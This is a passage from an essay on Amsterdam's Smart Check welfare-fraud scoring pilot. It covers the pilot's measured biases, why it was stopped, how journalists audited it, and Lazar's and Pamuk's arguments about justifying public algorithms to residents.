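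"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence of bias, though. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it was 12.2%, so the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 800 + 0.122 × 0.878 / 800), about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2.2 points could easily arise by chance. The real rates may have been higher, which would make the evidence stronger. But even a city that publishes its results may have too few cases to tell whether its model discriminates.

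Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. Some team members had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

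### What outsiders found and what they could not settle

When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in 2023, Amsterdam complied immediately. Elsewhere, the newsroom had spent months or years on such requests. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials in Rotterdam released key information by accident. Data-protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the totals. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

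These tests showed the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for. The journalists could also invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. But the journalists and the city both found the biases by counting outcomes, not by studying the curves. A curve can show that several addresses raise the score, but not that people in one group have more addresses or that their extra addresses are less often a sign of error. An auditor therefore has to count outcomes even when the model is interpretable.

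The people whom the city wanted to score needed less technical information. In late 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected to inputs such as year of birth, to the use of so much personal data, and to the lack of democratic control. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued.

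Openresearch.amsterdam calls this participation crucial, and it did improve the model, but the city treated an objection to the whole project as a list of faults to fix. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion in that group". But the council's argument from the 3% figure was not especially emotional, and the city could not have answered it by choosing different inputs.

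Critics still disagree about whether a government should score welfare applicants at all. Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination, and opposes using AI for such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks public-sector models, would allow profiling under strict conditions. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, whose work the city's handbook draws on, calls the question difficult. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, says that the caseworkers' selection has the same kinds of bias, so stopping the pilot did not avoid the problem.

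More disclosure would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides largely agree on the facts. It also would not show whether the false positive share was the right measure. A resident who thinks a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group would choose the false discovery rate, and would judge the reweighted model less fair than the original.

### Lazar: the public as the judge of authority

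Lazar would say that Amsterdam owed an explanation to all its residents, including those who will never apply for welfare. He argues that an algorithm gives whoever runs it one-way control, which good results alone cannot justify. Officials must also use that control properly, within limits and under rules, and be entitled to it. Lazar bases this entitlement on authorisation by residents, who give officials their power, typically by democratic means, and can together limit it. This authorisation restores some of the equality that the officials' power takes away.

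Residents can keep officials within these limits only if they can find out what officials are doing. Lazar argues that a state could hardly be legitimate, even if it used its power for good ends, if its citizens had no way to tell whether it followed its own rules or had any right to govern. He concludes that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether officials use their power properly. When officials rely on an algorithm, citizens need an explanation of it to do this. Lazar thinks the duty to explain algorithms to the community complements any right that individuals have to an explanation of their own case.

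By this standard, Amsterdam explained its model well but too late. City council members learned about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development and in the same month that officials planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking it to decide. If authority comes from authorisation, the council needed the explanation while it could still refuse on residents' behalf.

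The caseworkers' selection meets Lazar's standard even less well. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says recipients had always called it discriminatory, but the city had no figures until it needed a comparison for its model. The city has since promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times. When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it kept the caseworkers' selection, which residents could not inspect as they could the model.

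### Pamuk: a justification of the whole system

Lazar shows that officials owe the public an explanation but doesn't settle which kind would help. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk compares kinds of explanation by asking who gains power from each.

Counterfactuals give people more power to get what they want, but they reveal so little that recipients have to take them on trust. Whoever selects the counterfactual can therefore steer the recipient's life, which Pamuk considers subjection even when it empowers the recipient. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as stop drinking or move house. The parents can hardly refuse, and they cannot check whether the advice makes sense. Each parent who complies also makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

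Most people cannot use what technical transparency reveals. They depend on experts to select and explain the details, and officials often do too. These experts may work for the company that built the system, and voters cannot remove them. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores children in a Pennsylvania county for risk of maltreatment. The county published much of its data and methodology and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black or poor families, but officials never defended their choices in a forum accessible to those families.

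Pamuk therefore wants officials to justify the system as a whole. Such a justification has to be intelligible to the public and appeal to values, and it has to cover the system's effects on society. Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials could justify, and argues that explanation tools address the first two while citizens mostly need the other three. Amsterdam disclosed something about each:

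| What officials could justify | What Amsterdam disclosed |
|---|---|
| The result in one person's case | Which data led to a flag |
| The rule | The model and its 15 inputs |
| The aim and the measure of success | Fewer needless investigations, and why it chose the false positive share |
| How it trained the model, and how well | 3,400 past investigations, test results |
| The effects on different groups | Error rates by nationality, gender and age, and later for parents |

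The case supports Pamuk's view of what the public needs. The Participation Council argued about the system's purpose, inputs and proportionality without needing to read a curve. Political accountability also had some effect, because Groot Wassink had to expect that he would be asked for reasons in public, and he did not have good ones. He later explained that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

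The evidence on dependence is more mixed. Residents did rely on experts, since few people could have written the journalists' tests. But the city had built the model itself, and these experts had no contract with the city and published their code. Relying on several independent experts who can contradict officials is less worrying than relying on a supplier. Technical transparency also provided some of the material for a public justification, since the journalists could not have discovered how the model treated parents without access to it and its results.

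Pamuk also criticises Lazar for judging algorithms by fixed procedural standards. In 2020 the British government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the algorithm met Lazar's criteria, because a minister had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by a legally protected trait. The public still rejected the algorithm for favouring private schools, and two senior officials left their posts. Pamuk concludes that citizens should set the standards politically.

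The criticism is only partly fair to Lazar's 2022 paper, which also requires that the community be able to challenge decisions and replace those in power. The protests look like an example of that. But Pamuk is right that officials could not have learned what was wrong with the grades from a list of procedural requirements. Amsterdam could not have used such a list to choose a fairness measure either.

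### Objections to explaining systems to the public

A public justification may do little for an applicant whom the model has just flagged, who needs money soon and whose payment an investigation can delay. If a woman learns that the model wrongly flags women 22% more often, she has reason to be suspicious, but this does not show that her own application is in order. It would help her more to know that the number of addresses raised her score, because she could then explain why she had moved so often. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals help people in this way, and Lazar leaves room for individual rights of the kind European courts have been interpreting. Neither argument is a reason to withhold the individual explanation, which Smart Check could have given exactly.

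Disclosure might also help people cheat. Someone who knew all 15 curves and the 0.56 threshold could work out which assets to leave off the form. This is a reason for caution about publishing the curves, but much less so about publishing what Pamuk asks for, which is the system's aim, its error rates and its effects on different groups. Applicants could not use that information to get below the threshold. They also cannot change some inputs, such as whether they received benefits before. As a further protection, the city could have checked a small random sample of the applications that the model passed. Applicants could not have avoided these checks by studying the model, and the city could have used the results to estimate how many errors the model missed, though some people would have been checked without cause.

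The objection that few citizens have time to scrutinise such systems is harder to answer. Lighthouse Reports needed eight months, and people applying for welfare usually have more urgent concerns. Pamuk admits that a justification empowers the public only if there is an engaged audience and some way to sanction officials. Lazar's requirement is easier to meet, because citizens only have to be *able* to judge, and a few who do so can alert the rest. Those few still need time, access and some independence from the city. Amsterdam's Participation Council had met the developers three times before it asked them to stop, and it ceased to exist in 2024. Without a body like it, the work falls to journalists, who cannot investigate every model a city builds.
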